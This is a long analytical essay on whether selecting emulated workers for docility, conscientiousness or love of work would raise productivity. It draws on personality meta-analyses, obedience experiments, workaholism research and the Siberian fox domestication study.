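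Most research on personality and work uses five broad traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness to new ideas, and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Zell and Lesick's *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering 554,778 people. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.19 with performance, and the other four traits each had a correlation of about 0.1. These figures cover both job and academic performance. According to PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* (2022), conscientiousness matters more for academic performance than for job performance, while extraversion and emotional stability matter more for job performance.

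*A Century of Research on Conscientiousness at Work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) drew on 92 meta-analyses with over 1.1 million participants, covering 175 outcomes that included motivation and misconduct as well as performance. Conscientiousness was associated with better results on 98 percent of the outcomes, with an average correlation of 0.20. Its link with performance was weaker in highly complex jobs. This may be partly because conscientiousness combines several habits, including orderliness. A meta-analysis cited in *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity* found that orderly people did better in skilled and semiskilled work but worse as managers.

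Even these modest correlations may be too high. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) found that journals had published too few studies with small effects, which inflated the estimated correlation between conscientiousness and job performance by about 0.06.

In *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, Wilmot and Ones (2022) reviewed 142 meta-analyses with over 1.9 million participants. Agreeableness was associated with the better outcome for 93 percent of 275 variables, with an average correlation of 0.16. Agreeable people worked well in teams and followed social norms but put less emphasis on results.

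The raw figures of 0.13 and 0.32 suggest that ability follows the opposite pattern from conscientiousness and counts for more in complex jobs. Richardson and Norgate dispute this in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, because the newer test-battery studies show small and nearly uniform correlations at every level of complexity. Conscientiousness should therefore count for less in choosing a lawyer than in choosing a clerk, but it is less certain that ability should count for more.

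The best temperament also varies by trade. Wilmot and Ones recommend pairing conscientiousness with whichever second trait matters most in an occupation, according to Walton College's *How Personality and Occupation Interact*. If each trade chose its own templates, sales clans and nursing clans might differ more in temperament than salespeople and nurses do now.

### Good work, helpfulness and misconduct

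A supervisor's overall rating can mix three things: how well someone does the assigned tasks, how much they help colleagues, and whether they steal, bully or shirk. Sackett and colleagues note that studies often don't report which of these the raters had in mind. Ability has traditionally predicted task performance better than it predicts helpfulness or misconduct. In the US Army's Project A, which Cucina and Hayes describe, ability predicted soldiers' core technical proficiency at 0.63 but predicted a factor based on supervisor and peer ratings at only 0.15.

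Agreeableness does more to prevent misconduct than to improve output. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007), in *Interpersonal Deviance, Organizational Deviance, and Their Common Correlates*, found that agreeableness correlated at −0.46 with mistreating colleagues and −0.32 with offences against the employer, such as theft. Its correlation with overall performance is only about 0.1. A lawyer two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be expected to perform 0.2 standard deviations better than average, which is about 5 percent more output at Hanson's spread of productivity. But her expected level of misconduct towards colleagues would be 0.9 standard deviations below average.

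Agreeableness is only a rough stand-in for docility, but the pattern suggests that docility would benefit Caplan's owner mostly by preventing trouble. The size of that benefit depends on the job. A copy that runs for two hours has little time to help a colleague and little use for stolen money, while one that manages client accounts for thirty years has many chances to help colleagues or to steal. If she turns out to be a thief, many other copies of her may be thieves too.

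### Checking Hanson's list

The table repeats the earlier test of Hanson's list of qualities, using measured correlations instead of invented ones. These are the revised figures from Sackett and colleagues, with the lower figure for ability from studies done this century. As before, multiplying a trait's correlation with performance by 5.4 gives the expected average on that trait for the 1,000 most productive of 10 billion people.

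| Quality | Correlation with performance | Expected average, in standard deviations above the mean | Templates below today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | 0.22 to 0.31 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1 in 9 to 1 in 26 |
| Conscientious | 0.21 | 1.1 | 1 in 8 |
| Extraverted | 0.11 | 0.6 | 3 in 10 |
| Agreeable | 0.10 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 |
| Calm | 0.09 | 0.5 | 3 in 10 |

All five predictions are correct in direction, but only the first two are strong. If ability correlates with job performance at 0.51, as Schmidt and Hunter estimated, the templates would average 2.8 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and hardly any would be below average.

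The three weaker predictors improve when personality tests ask how people behave at work instead of in general. The correlation with performance rises to 0.23 for calm, 0.21 for extraversion and 0.19 for agreeableness. With these correlations, the templates would average at least one standard deviation above the mean on each trait. Since Hanson's emulations spend most of their time working, these figures may be more useful for predicting what they would be like to deal with.

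Grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals, has indirect support because Wilmot and Ones found that perseverance is among the variables most closely tied to conscientiousness, but it may add little to the list as a separate item. Sackett and colleagues do not rank mindfulness, early rising, marriage or religion, so their figures are not evidence for or against those predictions.

Hanson also expects most emulations to have at least 50 years of subjective experience. Years of experience correlate with job performance at only 0.07, so employers have little reason to prefer very old workers for their experience alone. But most people in the studies behind this figure had probably finished the steepest part of their learning, so a beginner may still be much worse than a veteran.

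### The top thousandth

All of these correlations come from ordinary workers, and they may not hold among the best. If ability correlates with performance at 0.31 across everyone, the correlation falls to 0.08 among people in the top thousandth for ability, where the standard deviation of ability is only about a quarter as large. An extra point of ability still helps just as much, but these candidates differ so little in ability that their differences in performance come mostly from other things.

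The relationship between conscientiousness and performance may also be nonlinear. If conscientiousness predicts performance mainly because careless lawyers miss deadlines, it will separate bad lawyers from average ones but do little to identify the best, who all meet their deadlines. Past some point, more conscientiousness might even reduce performance, as orderliness seems to in managers. The calculation of 5.4 times the correlation assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

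Existing studies are too small to test how well traits predict performance among the very best workers. The top thousandth of the 40,740 workers in the recent studies of ability would be about 41 people. A correlation calculated from so few has a standard error of about 0.16, larger than most of the personality effects in question. Supervisors' ratings are also too coarse, since a scale that stops at "excellent" cannot separate an excellent lawyer from the best one in the country.

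A better study would measure the traits of a million or more people before their careers began, for example at military conscription, and later record what they produced. The top thousandth would then contain at least 1,000 people, enough to reduce the standard error to about 0.03. The study would have to follow everyone, including those who failed, to avoid the false trade-offs that appear among people who have already been selected.

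Such a study could test Hanson's projection. If a trait correlates with performance at 0.2 and the relationship is linear, the top tenth of performers should average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on that trait, and the top thousandth 0.67. If the average stopped rising between those two groups, the most productive people would be less unusual in temperament than Hanson expects. But his 1,000 templates would be one in ten million, and a study of a million people would be too small to test the projection at that level.

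## Whether docility costs creativity and judgement

Hanson and Caplan disagree about what an employer gives up by choosing a worker who never argues. Caplan values docility because it saves the cost of coercion, and he wrote on Econlib that emulation would produce the model slaves of science fiction sooner than genetic engineering. Hanson doubts that docile people suit work that needs creativity, careful thought or initiative. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that none of the dozens of articles he had used on what makes workers productive claimed that robot-like people do best in modern jobs. This is weak evidence, because the researchers may never have looked for such people. Studies of creativity, speaking up at work and obedience are more useful, although almost none measure docility itself.

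### Are original people harder to manage?

In 1998 the psychologist Gregory Feist pooled nearly half a century of research on the personalities of scientists and artists. Gwern Branwen's *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists* quotes his account of the 26 studies that compared scientists with non-scientists. Scientists were about half a standard deviation more conscientious and about 0.3 standard deviations less open to experience. The typical scientist is therefore careful and a little conventional, which would suit Caplan's owner well.

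But creative scientists differ from their less creative colleagues in ways that would suit him less. Matuschak, in *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, reports Feist's finding that they scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on flexibility, 0.53 higher on dominance and 0.50 higher on a scale called "achievement via independence". They also scored 0.39 higher on extraversion and 0.31 higher on openness to experience.

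Of these traits, dominance and independence are closest to the opposite of docility. A gap of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so docility and scientific creativity might correlate at about −0.25. Even so, with a gap of 0.53 standard deviations, about three in ten creative scientists would be less dominant than the average scientist in the other group.

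Success may also make people more independent, since an eminent scientist can more safely ignore her head of department. Feist describes two studies that bear on this. In 1971, Ravenna Helson compared creative women mathematicians with less creative ones of the same IQ. Observers who did not know which were which rated the creative women as more rebellious and non-conforming. Feist and Frank Barron followed a group of people from age 27 to 72, so they had measured personality before most of the achievements. Tolerance and psychological mindedness (an interest in how other people think and feel) explained up to 20 percent of the variation in lifetime creativity beyond what intellect and early promise explained. But a docile person could have plenty of both traits.

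Research on agreeableness is more encouraging for Caplan. *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Model and Innovation Behavior* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combined 91 studies covering 32,786 people. Innovative behaviour correlated at 0.41 with openness, 0.35 with extraversion, 0.29 with conscientiousness and 0.12 with agreeableness, so agreeable people seem, if anything, slightly more innovative than others. An earlier meta-analysis by Zare and Flinchbaugh, which the paper cites, found correlations of 0.46 for openness, 0.27 for extraversion and 0.18 for conscientiousness.

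However, Zhu and colleagues included only studies in which people rated their own innovation. This matters because a review of 96 studies, *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity* (2017), found that the share of creativity explained by personality varied up to eightfold between types of assessment, and that personality was more closely related to self-reports than to outsiders' ratings. The finding on openness is safer, because *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity* (2023) linked supervisors' ratings of creativity at work to openness, extraversion and conscientiousness.

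Agreeableness is also a poor substitute for docility in this calculation. If agreeableness correlates with innovation at 0.12 and with docility at 0.5 (an invented figure), the correlation between docility and innovation could be anything from −0.80 to 0.92. Even a perfect study of agreeableness would not settle the dispute without a direct measure of docility.

### Better ideas, or more persistence with them?

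Disagreeable people might seem original because they have better ideas or because they push their ideas harder. Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, ran two laboratory studies to separate these explanations. In the first, with 201 people, disagreeable participants' ideas were generally no more original than other participants' ideas, but groups were more likely to use the disagreeable members' ideas.

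In the second study, 291 people joined online groups with confederates who secretly worked for the researchers. The confederates offered either original or ordinary ideas and gave either supportive or unsupportive feedback. Disagreeable participants shared more original ideas than others only if the confederates were original and unsupportive. When the confederates were original and supportive, disagreeable people came up with less creative proposals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*.

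If these results hold outside the laboratory, an employer who reads every proposal can copy an agreeable inventor and has little need for a pushy one. Pushiness would still help workers who have to persuade people, such as lawyers negotiating contracts. But the sessions were short, and the British Psychological Society points out that the benefits of disagreeableness might not last over months or years of working together. Colleagues may eventually avoid working with someone who wins every argument.

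### What silence costs

A docile worker may also keep quiet when something is wrong. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines voice as volunteering suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher up. Silence means withholding them, which deprives the organisation of what the worker knows. People may stay silent because they fear the manager's reaction, but SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. Many employees expect speaking up to change nothing. An employer could reduce that kind of silence by acting on what workers report, without choosing different workers.

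Airline crews are a good test because cockpit recorders preserve what people said as the danger grew. Psych Safety's *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* summarises a study in which Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) coded 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody raised a safety concern in all but two of the accidents, but the response from the rest of the crew varied.

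The study covers only accidents and leaves out flights on which a captain heeded a warning and landed safely, so it cannot show how many crashes speaking up prevents. Recorders also miss the concerns that people keep to themselves. In *The sounds of safety silence*, the same researchers call this silence a critical contributor to accidents. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie studied 45 flight-deck transcripts in *Safety listening in high-risk situations* and found that crews who engaged with a warning could build a shared and accurate picture of the risk.

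An airline might therefore want different kinds of docility in captains and first officers. An obedient first officer may say too little, while a captain who is docile in Simon's sense, meaning ready to learn from others, is more likely to listen.

The value of a worker who questions her instructions depends on how often they are wrong and how much the mistakes cost. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and an independent-minded lawyer catches half of these. She also queries one sound instruction in 50, and each of these queries wastes $20 of her manager's time. Her needless questions cost about 40 cents per instruction, so her independence pays for itself if a serious mistake costs more than about $800. A mistake in a standard letter would seldom cost that much, but a bad clause in a merger could cost thousands of times as much.

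Copying reduces the need for every worker to exercise judgement, because if 1,000 copies are about to receive the same instruction, only one person needs to question it. A firm could show the instruction to an independent-minded checker before docile copies carry it out. This works less well if each copy gets different instructions from a different client.

### Obedience to harmful orders

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would hurt someone because an authority told them to. A researcher told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, making each shock stronger than the last. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an accomplice who cried out as if in pain. If the participant hesitated, the researcher told them to go on. In the best-known versions, about two thirds of participants continued to the strongest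 shock.

Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, moved the experiment to a television studio. They told 76 adults from the Paris area that they were helping to test a new game show. A well-known weather presenter, acting as host, told them to shock a fellow contestant for each mistake, in 20-volt steps from 20 to 460 volts. The contestant began to grunt at 80 volts, later screamed and begged for it to stop, and fell silent after 420.

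In the standard version, 81 percent of the 32 participants went to the end. When a production assistant ran on stage and said the game was immoral, the host dismissed her objection, and 74 percent of the participants in that version still obeyed. But only two of seven people went to the end when the host left the stage early on.

*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) compared the personality scores of 66 participants in a Milgram-style experiment with the strongest shock each had given. Researchers collected the scores about eight months after the experiment, in a phone call presented as an unrelated opinion poll. Shock strength correlated at 0.34 with conscientiousness and 0.26 with agreeableness, and hardly at all with the other three Big Five traits. People who placed themselves further to the political left gave weaker shocks.

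These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 66 people. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.11 to 0.54 for conscientiousness and from 0.03 to 0.47 for agreeableness. The participants also answered the personality questions after the game, and playing it might have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people could refuse an unethical request or report it. No standard personality measure predicted who obeyed in that experiment.

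If the correlations are real, an employer could get an obedient workforce without trying to. On the figures in the previous section, the 1,000 most productive people would average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness and 0.5 in agreeableness. The expected score in this kind of obedience for someone with those traits would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average, with the ends of the confidence intervals giving about 0.1 and 0.7. The earlier research on misconduct found that agreeable workers seldom mistreat colleagues on their own initiative. Some of them may still be more willing than other people to harm a stranger when the boss insists.

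Copying could also remove the occasional refusal that now stops a bad order. If 81 percent of ordinary people would carry out a harmful order, and ten people decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will refuse. Ten copies of one lawyer, started from the same state and given the same order, will mostly decide alike. An employer could try the order on a few copies first and learn which kind of pressure makes her comply. The employer would control both the choice of person and the situation, and the game show suggests that the situation matters at least as much as the person.

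Workers' docility may harm even an employer who gives only lawful, sensible orders. A thief who gains access to the channel the firm uses to send instructions, or a manager who misreads a regulation, could cause a thousand obedient workers to do damage before anyone objects.

### One template or two

Suppose a firm has 1,000 routine jobs and 10 inventive ones, and can fill them all from one template or use two. An independent-minded worker does the routine job as well as a docile one, but every 30 copies of her need a minder who costs $150 a day, or $5 a day per copy. Finding, scanning, training and testing a second template costs $2 million, or $2,000 a day over 1,000 working days.

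The firm also needs to know how much less a docile inventor would produce. The estimates here assume that the best inventor's work is worth $1,000 a day, that output varies as widely as in other complex jobs, and that a docile template must come from the most docile tenth of 10 billion people. If docility and inventiveness are unrelated, the best docile inventor produces about 15 percent less than the best inventor overall, a loss of $150 a day per inventive post. If they correlate at −0.25, as Feist's figures loosely suggest, the loss is about 36 percent, or $360 a day.

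The table gives the firm's daily gain or loss compared with filling every post from one docile template.

| Extra supervision per routine post | Loss per inventive post from using a docile inventor | Two templates | One independent template | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $150 | −$500 | −$3,500 | One docile template |
| $5 | $360 | +$1,600 | −$1,400 | Two templates |
| $1 | $360 | +$1,600 | +$2,600 | One independent template |

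Using two templates is better than using only the docile one if better inventions in the ten inventive posts are worth more than $2,000 a day in total. It is better than using only the independent one if supervising independent workers in the thousand routine posts would cost more than $2,000 a day. If there are few inventive posts and a second template is expensive, the docile worker gets all the jobs, even though the firm knows that somebody else would invent better things.

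Using two templates can become the better choice if the inventors also check orders. Suppose that once in every 100 working days the firm sends all its routine workers a mistaken instruction that costs $150 per post. If the independent-minded inventors see instructions first and catch half the mistakes, they save another $750 a day on average. In the first row of the table, two templates would then come out $250 ahead.

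A cheaper second template would matter more. In Hanson's economy, a firm could rent inventors from a clan that already works for hundreds of others, so it would pay only a small part of the cost of finding and training them. If that brought the extra cost down to $200 a day, using two templates would be the better choice in all three cases. Caplan's docile workers would then hold 99 percent of the posts, and the inventors would be more like those Hanson describes. However, a mixed team might quarrel more than a team of docile copies, and the example doesn't account for that.

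### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the correlation between docility and originality among very able people. The study of a million people proposed earlier could supply it if researchers also measured how readily people follow instructions they disagree with, and later had outside judges score the originality of their work. The top thousandth would easily include enough people to distinguish a correlation of −0.25 from zero. In the example above, whether the firm uses one template or two depends on which of those values is correct.

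Judgement needs a separate test, because a person can have original ideas and still carry out a foolish order. An experimenter could hide mistakes in the instructions for a real job, then count how many mistakes each worker reports and how many sound instructions each worker queries. The experimenter should also tell half the workers to look for mistakes, since docile people may stay silent only because nobody has asked them to speak, and an owner could fix that with one more instruction. If docile workers who were told to look reported as many mistakes as independent-minded workers did, and their ideas were as good, Caplan would be right that docility does little harm. If they still followed instructions they could see were wrong, Hanson's objection would apply even to many routine jobs.

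## Whether love of work makes better workers

Hanson expects most emulations to be workaholics who love their jobs, but psychologists usually distinguish overwork from love of work. One lawyer may work until midnight because a merger fascinates her, and another because she feels guilty whenever she goes home. Anyone choosing which of them to copy a million times needs to know which does better work and which will still be doing it in ten years.

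### Engagement, workaholism and interest

Work engagement is energetic, absorbed and willing involvement in one's work. Researchers usually measure it with the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, which asks people how often they feel vigour, dedication and absorption, using statements such as "At my work, I feel bursting with energy". An engaged lawyer looks forward to Monday and loses track of time over a difficult clause, but she can enjoy a weekend off.

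Workaholism means working excessively under an inner compulsion, whether or not one enjoys it. For example, a workaholic lawyer checks contracts on holiday because she cannot relax until she has. Some early writers used the word for happy high achievers, but according to Taris and de Jonge (2023), in *Workaholism*, most research since 2000 has treated it as a kind of addiction. The Dutch Work Addiction Scale combines questions from two older questionnaires. Some are about guilt and neglected leisure, such as spending more time working than with friends or on hobbies, and others are about drive, such as "I often feel there's something inside me that drives me to work hard".

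Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they enjoy a task, or by leaving them alone with it and watching whether they continue without a reward. The slow enthusiast from the earlier example has plenty of it, since she reads about contract law in the evenings. She might still dislike her firm, and might lose interest if it moved her to divorce cases.

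These kinds of devotion overlap. In a 1992 study that Taris and de Jonge describe, Spence and Robbins found a group of "enthusiastic workaholics", who felt driven to work and also enjoyed it. Hanson's typical worker sounds like one of them. Di Stefano and Gaudiino (2019), in *Workaholism and work engagement*, pooled 35 studies and found that people who worked excessively or compulsively were also more absorbed in their work. The effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.28, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. People who worked excessively were also slightly more dedicated (0.14), but the summary does not list vigour among the associations. A lawyer who cannot stop thinking about a case will probably call herself absorbed whether she enjoys it or is tormented by it, so an employer who looked only for absorption could easily copy someone who feels driven to work but does not enjoy it.

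### Which kind goes with good work

*All Work and No Play?*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Malissa Clark and colleagues, covered 89 studies of workaholism. Workaholism had a correlation of 0.40 with burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism about work. It had no significant link with job performance, although that result came from only 12 samples with 6,726 people. Later studies reviewed by Taris and de Jonge found either no link or a negative one. In one of them, Norwegian nurses with high workaholism scores were more likely to doze off at work and to harm themselves or others.

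Workaholics work more than their colleagues but achieve no more. Part of the reason may be perfectionism and unwillingness to delegate, which QIC-WD's *Workaholism* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists among the traits most strongly related to workaholism. A lawyer with both traits may keep rewriting a sound clause and then refuse to let anyone else check it. Workaholics also tend to take on tasks outside their duties, which can please a manager without improving their assigned work.

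If workaholism has no correlation with performance, the most productive people in the world would be about as workaholic as the average person today. Hanson's elite would then be workaholics only in the everyday sense of working long hours. The same summary reports that workaholics enjoy their work more than other people, so compulsion does not rule out the love of work he expects.

Engagement has a much stronger link with performance. Christian, Garza and Slaughter (2011), in *Work Engagement*, found that it had a correlation of 0.43 with how well people did their assigned tasks and 0.34 with how much they did beyond those tasks, such as helping colleagues. The link remained when they controlled for job satisfaction and commitment. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance*, a newer meta-analysis of 174 studies, reports correlations of 0.36. At that level, the 1,000 most productive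 of 10 billion people would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in engagement, more than for any quality on Hanson's list.

That prediction is probably too high. *The meaning, antecedents and outcomes of employee engagement*, a synthesis of 214 studies, found that engagement's link with task performance had the most robust evidence, but criticised the field for relying too much on surveys taken at a single time. Someone in a good mood may rate both her energy and her work highly. Success can also make people engaged, since it is easier to look forward to a job one is good at.

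Engagement also depends on the job. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New meta-analysis on job demands, resources, outcomes and work engagement* describes results from 119,420 people. Engagement correlated at 0.48 with personal resources, which include confidence and optimism, and at 0.45 with opportunities to develop. If an employer scans an engaged partner in a law firm and has her copies check the same standard lease all day, the copies inherit her confidence but not the interesting clients and chances of promotion that also made her engaged.

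### Quality, quantity and pay

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) covers the largest body of evidence on intrinsic motivation, with 183 samples and 212,468 people. After correction for measurement error, intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.26 with overall performance, 0.35 with the quality of output and 0.26 with the quantity.

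When intrinsic motivation and financial incentives were put into one equation, intrinsic motivation had a weight of 0.35 in predicting the quality of work and incentives had a weight of 0.06. For quantity, the weights were 0.24 and 0.33. The figures for incentives drew on an older meta-analysis. An employer should therefore care a good deal about whether a lawyer likes mergers if he wants a merger agreement without mistakes, but paying by the form may work as well when he needs many forms filled in quickly.

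More than 90% of the people in this research were in schools or universities. The 42 workplace samples gave a higher correlation, 0.34, but workplace studies may rely more on people's opinions of performance. Across all the samples, the correlation was 0.39 for subjective measures and 0.26 for objective ones, so 0.26 is the safer guide for an employer who counts finished contracts.

Interest and pay can work together. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.45 when the incentive was only loosely tied to results, as with a salary, and 0.30 when it was tied directly, as with piecework. Cerasoli and colleagues suggest that a direct incentive crowds out interest because it gives people another strong reason to perform.

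Incentives may be harder to use on short-lived copies. A bonus means little to a lawyer who will exist for two hours, unless she cares about the clan that receives it. Pay may not improve performance much anyway, since Irsova's meta-analysis of economists' experiments found only a weak effect even in the laboratory. If a copy has no future in which to spend her pay or advance her career, her interest in the task is one of the few motives an employer can rely on.

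### What longer hours produce

Love of work might also raise output by keeping people at work longer. The best evidence on how output changes with hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist John Pencavel (2015) analysed government investigators' records of the workers, most of whom were women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Output was also lower when they did not have Sunday off.

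Hanson forecasts a 12-hour working day, or 84 hours over a seven-day week. His other figure of ten hours a day comes to 70. If emulations tired as the munition workers did, any clan could cut the last two hours of a ten-hour day and lose hardly any output. Hanson's estimate that the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day assumes instead that every hour is equally productive.

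Employers have an economic reason to want emulations to work longer than this. A factory that pays by the hour loses money on an hour that produces almost nothing, but an emulation costs the same each day whether she works or rests. If a tenth hour adds even half a percent to her output, it lowers the cost of each contract, provided it doesn't slow her down the next day or make her demand higher pay. Her employer would stop only when another hour reduced her total output. A worker who loves the job is useful because she may work that extra hour willingly.

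Pencavel's curve is also an average for ordinary workers, and someone choosing a template could look for unusual stamina. Some people may be able to work 70 productive hours a week where most manage 50. Records of hours and output can't show whether love of the job increases stamina, because they don't include which of the women liked making shells.

### Tired bodies and tired minds

Some of what slowed the munition workers was physical. They stood at machines, handled metal and travelled home in wartime conditions. An emulated lawyer has no aching back or commute and cannot catch influenza. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Clark linked the habit of constant work to heart attacks, high blood pressure, poor sleep, strain and burnout. Of these, heart attacks and high blood pressure would disappear, because an emulation has no heart.

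Poor sleep probably would not disappear, because the need for sleep comes largely from the brain, and an emulation that reproduces how the brain works should get sleepy too. An employer could replace a tired emulation with a copy saved when she was rested, but the copy would not remember the morning's negotiations. Engineers might eventually learn to remove sleepiness without erasing memories, though that would take more understanding of the brain than Hanson assumes.

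Burnout is even harder to blame on the body. A lawyer who has decided after fifteen years that her clients are crooks and her work is pointless will think so whatever body she has. *The link between burnout and job performance* (2023) reports that a feeling of being ineffective, one part of burnout, correlated at −0.41 with performance in corporate roles and −0.23 in customer-facing roles. Some of that feeling may be accurate, since people who perform badly often know it.

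Workaholism therefore does more harm in longer jobs. Clark told the Rotman School that it may bring a temporary boost to productivity that people cannot sustain. A copy that runs for two hours doesn't need to sustain the boost, but if a copy manages the same accounts for thirty years, her compulsion would probably harm her work as well as her happiness.

The case for choosing compulsive workers is weak even for short jobs. Any boost to their output may come from longer hours, which a copy that runs for only two hours cannot work, and the perfectionism that often accompanies workaholism can slow any job. Research on today's workers gives little support to Bostrom's suspicion that an anxious fixation on the task might be the most productive mood. But that research compares different people, while copies would make it possible to compare the same person in different moods.

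### Accepting less pay for loved work

An employer may also gain because people accept lower pay for work they like. This is hard to detect by comparing different people's salaries, because the most able people often get both better pay and more interesting work. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern instead asked biologists with doctorates about all their job offers and compared the offers each person had received. Jobs that let scientists publish their research paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less than jobs that did not. The discount disappeared when he compared offers across different people.

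Scientists may accept some of that discount as an investment in their careers. Publishing builds a reputation that will help a scientist find her next job, so she might take lower pay now even if she disliked writing papers. A copy who will run for a day has no next job, although her clan would benefit from the reputation.

A 20 percent discount on pay lowers the cost of each contract as much as a 25 percent rise in output, which is about one standard deviation in Hanson's spread of productivity. By comparison, if the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance is 0.26, a worker two standard deviations above average in motivation would be expected to produce about 13 percent more than the average worker. An employer who hires her gains from both better work and lower pay, and the lower pay may be the larger gain.

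Copying would change what an employer gains from a worker's enthusiasm. An employer who has already tried out a lawyer's copies knows how productive she is, so he learns little more from her enthusiasm. She would still accept lower pay for work she loves, but this discount shrinks as wages approach the cost of hardware, because she then has little pay left to give up. If every firm can rent copies of her, competition will force firms to pass most of the saving on to customers.

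### What devoted workers put up with

For *The Call of the Wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand in the United States and Canada. Most had college degrees, yet on average they earned less than $25,000 a year. Those who felt they were born to work with animals found the job more meaningful and were more willing to sacrifice money, time and comfort for it. Bunderson and Thompson thought this made them easier for managers to exploit.

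But the same zookeepers expected more of their zoos. They thought management had a duty to look after the animals properly, and they watched for signs that it was failing. Love of work is therefore a poor substitute for docility. A lawyer who loves contract law may accept low pay and late nights without complaint, then refuse to sign a sloppy contract. Caplan's owner would have to look for docility separately, though an employer who wants sound contracts might be glad of the refusal.

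Other people's beliefs about devotion matter too. In a series of experiments, Kim and colleagues (2020, *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation*) found that people thought it more acceptable for managers to ask for unpaid overtime or demeaning tasks outside the job if the worker was passionate about the work. Participants assumed that such a worker would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward. Those who read about a badly treated worker were also more likely to assume that she was passionate.

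The second result should worry anyone who expects buyers of copies to notice whether their workers are happy. An owner who sees a thousand copies working through the night has a convenient reason to conclude that they love the work. The copies might be absorbed in it, driven by guilt, or afraid of what happens to those who stop.

### Choosing between kinds of devotion

For a job that lasts years and needs judgement, a buyer should want someone who is interested in the work but can set it aside, because engagement and intrinsic motivation are associated with better performance, and workaholism is associated with burnout. For a job of an hour or two, the worker's long-term habits matter less than her mood at the start. For simple, easily counted work, pay tied to results may motivate a worker as much as love of the task, if the copy or her clan has a use for the money.

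A buyer who requires interest in the work should lose very little ability. Suppose an employer searches 10 billion people for the most productive one who is also in the top tenth for love of the job. If the two traits were unrelated, the requirement would reduce output by about 8 percent. With a correlation of 0.26, the most productive person alive has a nearly two-in-three chance of meeting it, and the expected loss falls below 2 percent. This calculation, like the earlier ones, extends a correlation from ordinary workers to extremes that nobody has studied. It also applies to one job at a time, since a person who loves contract law may hate plumbing. A buyer might therefore need different templates for different trades, even if one clan could learn them all.

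A tester could use copies to tell interest from compulsion more reliably than with a questionnaire. The tester could start a hundred copies of a lawyer from one saved state and give them a free week, with contracts available and other pleasant things to do. If the lawyer had strong intrinsic motivation, the copies would probably draft some contracts for fun. The tester could then forbid another hundred copies to work for a week. QIC-WD quotes a statement from a newer workaholism questionnaire, "I feel upset if I cannot continue to work". Copies of an engaged lawyer should enjoy most of the week off, while copies of a workaholic should spend much of it restless and guilty. The tester would also have to convince both groups that their behavior had no consequences, because a lawyer who feared her clan might lose its contract would have good reason to appear keen.

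## What happened when animals were selected for tameness or output

An employer who picks a template because she is docile or loves contract law also gets her other traits. Animal breeders face a similar problem, because selecting for one trait often changes others. In the most famous example, a Russian experiment on foxes, geneticists selected for tameness far more strongly than anyone has ever selected people for docility.

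### The Siberian foxes

Dmitry Belyaev, who ran a genetics institute in Novosibirsk, wanted to know why so many domestic animals have floppy ears, patchy coats and long breeding seasons. He suspected that people had selected the first domestic animals for tameness and that the other changes had followed. In 1959 he began to test this with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later led the work, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

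When a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead, and repeated both tests every month until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then sorted the foxes into three classes. The least tame fled or bit when handled, the middle class put up with handling, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined at people. By the 1990s the team was breeding from only 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, so that any change would come from their genes.

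In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 2 percent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share was 18 percent in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

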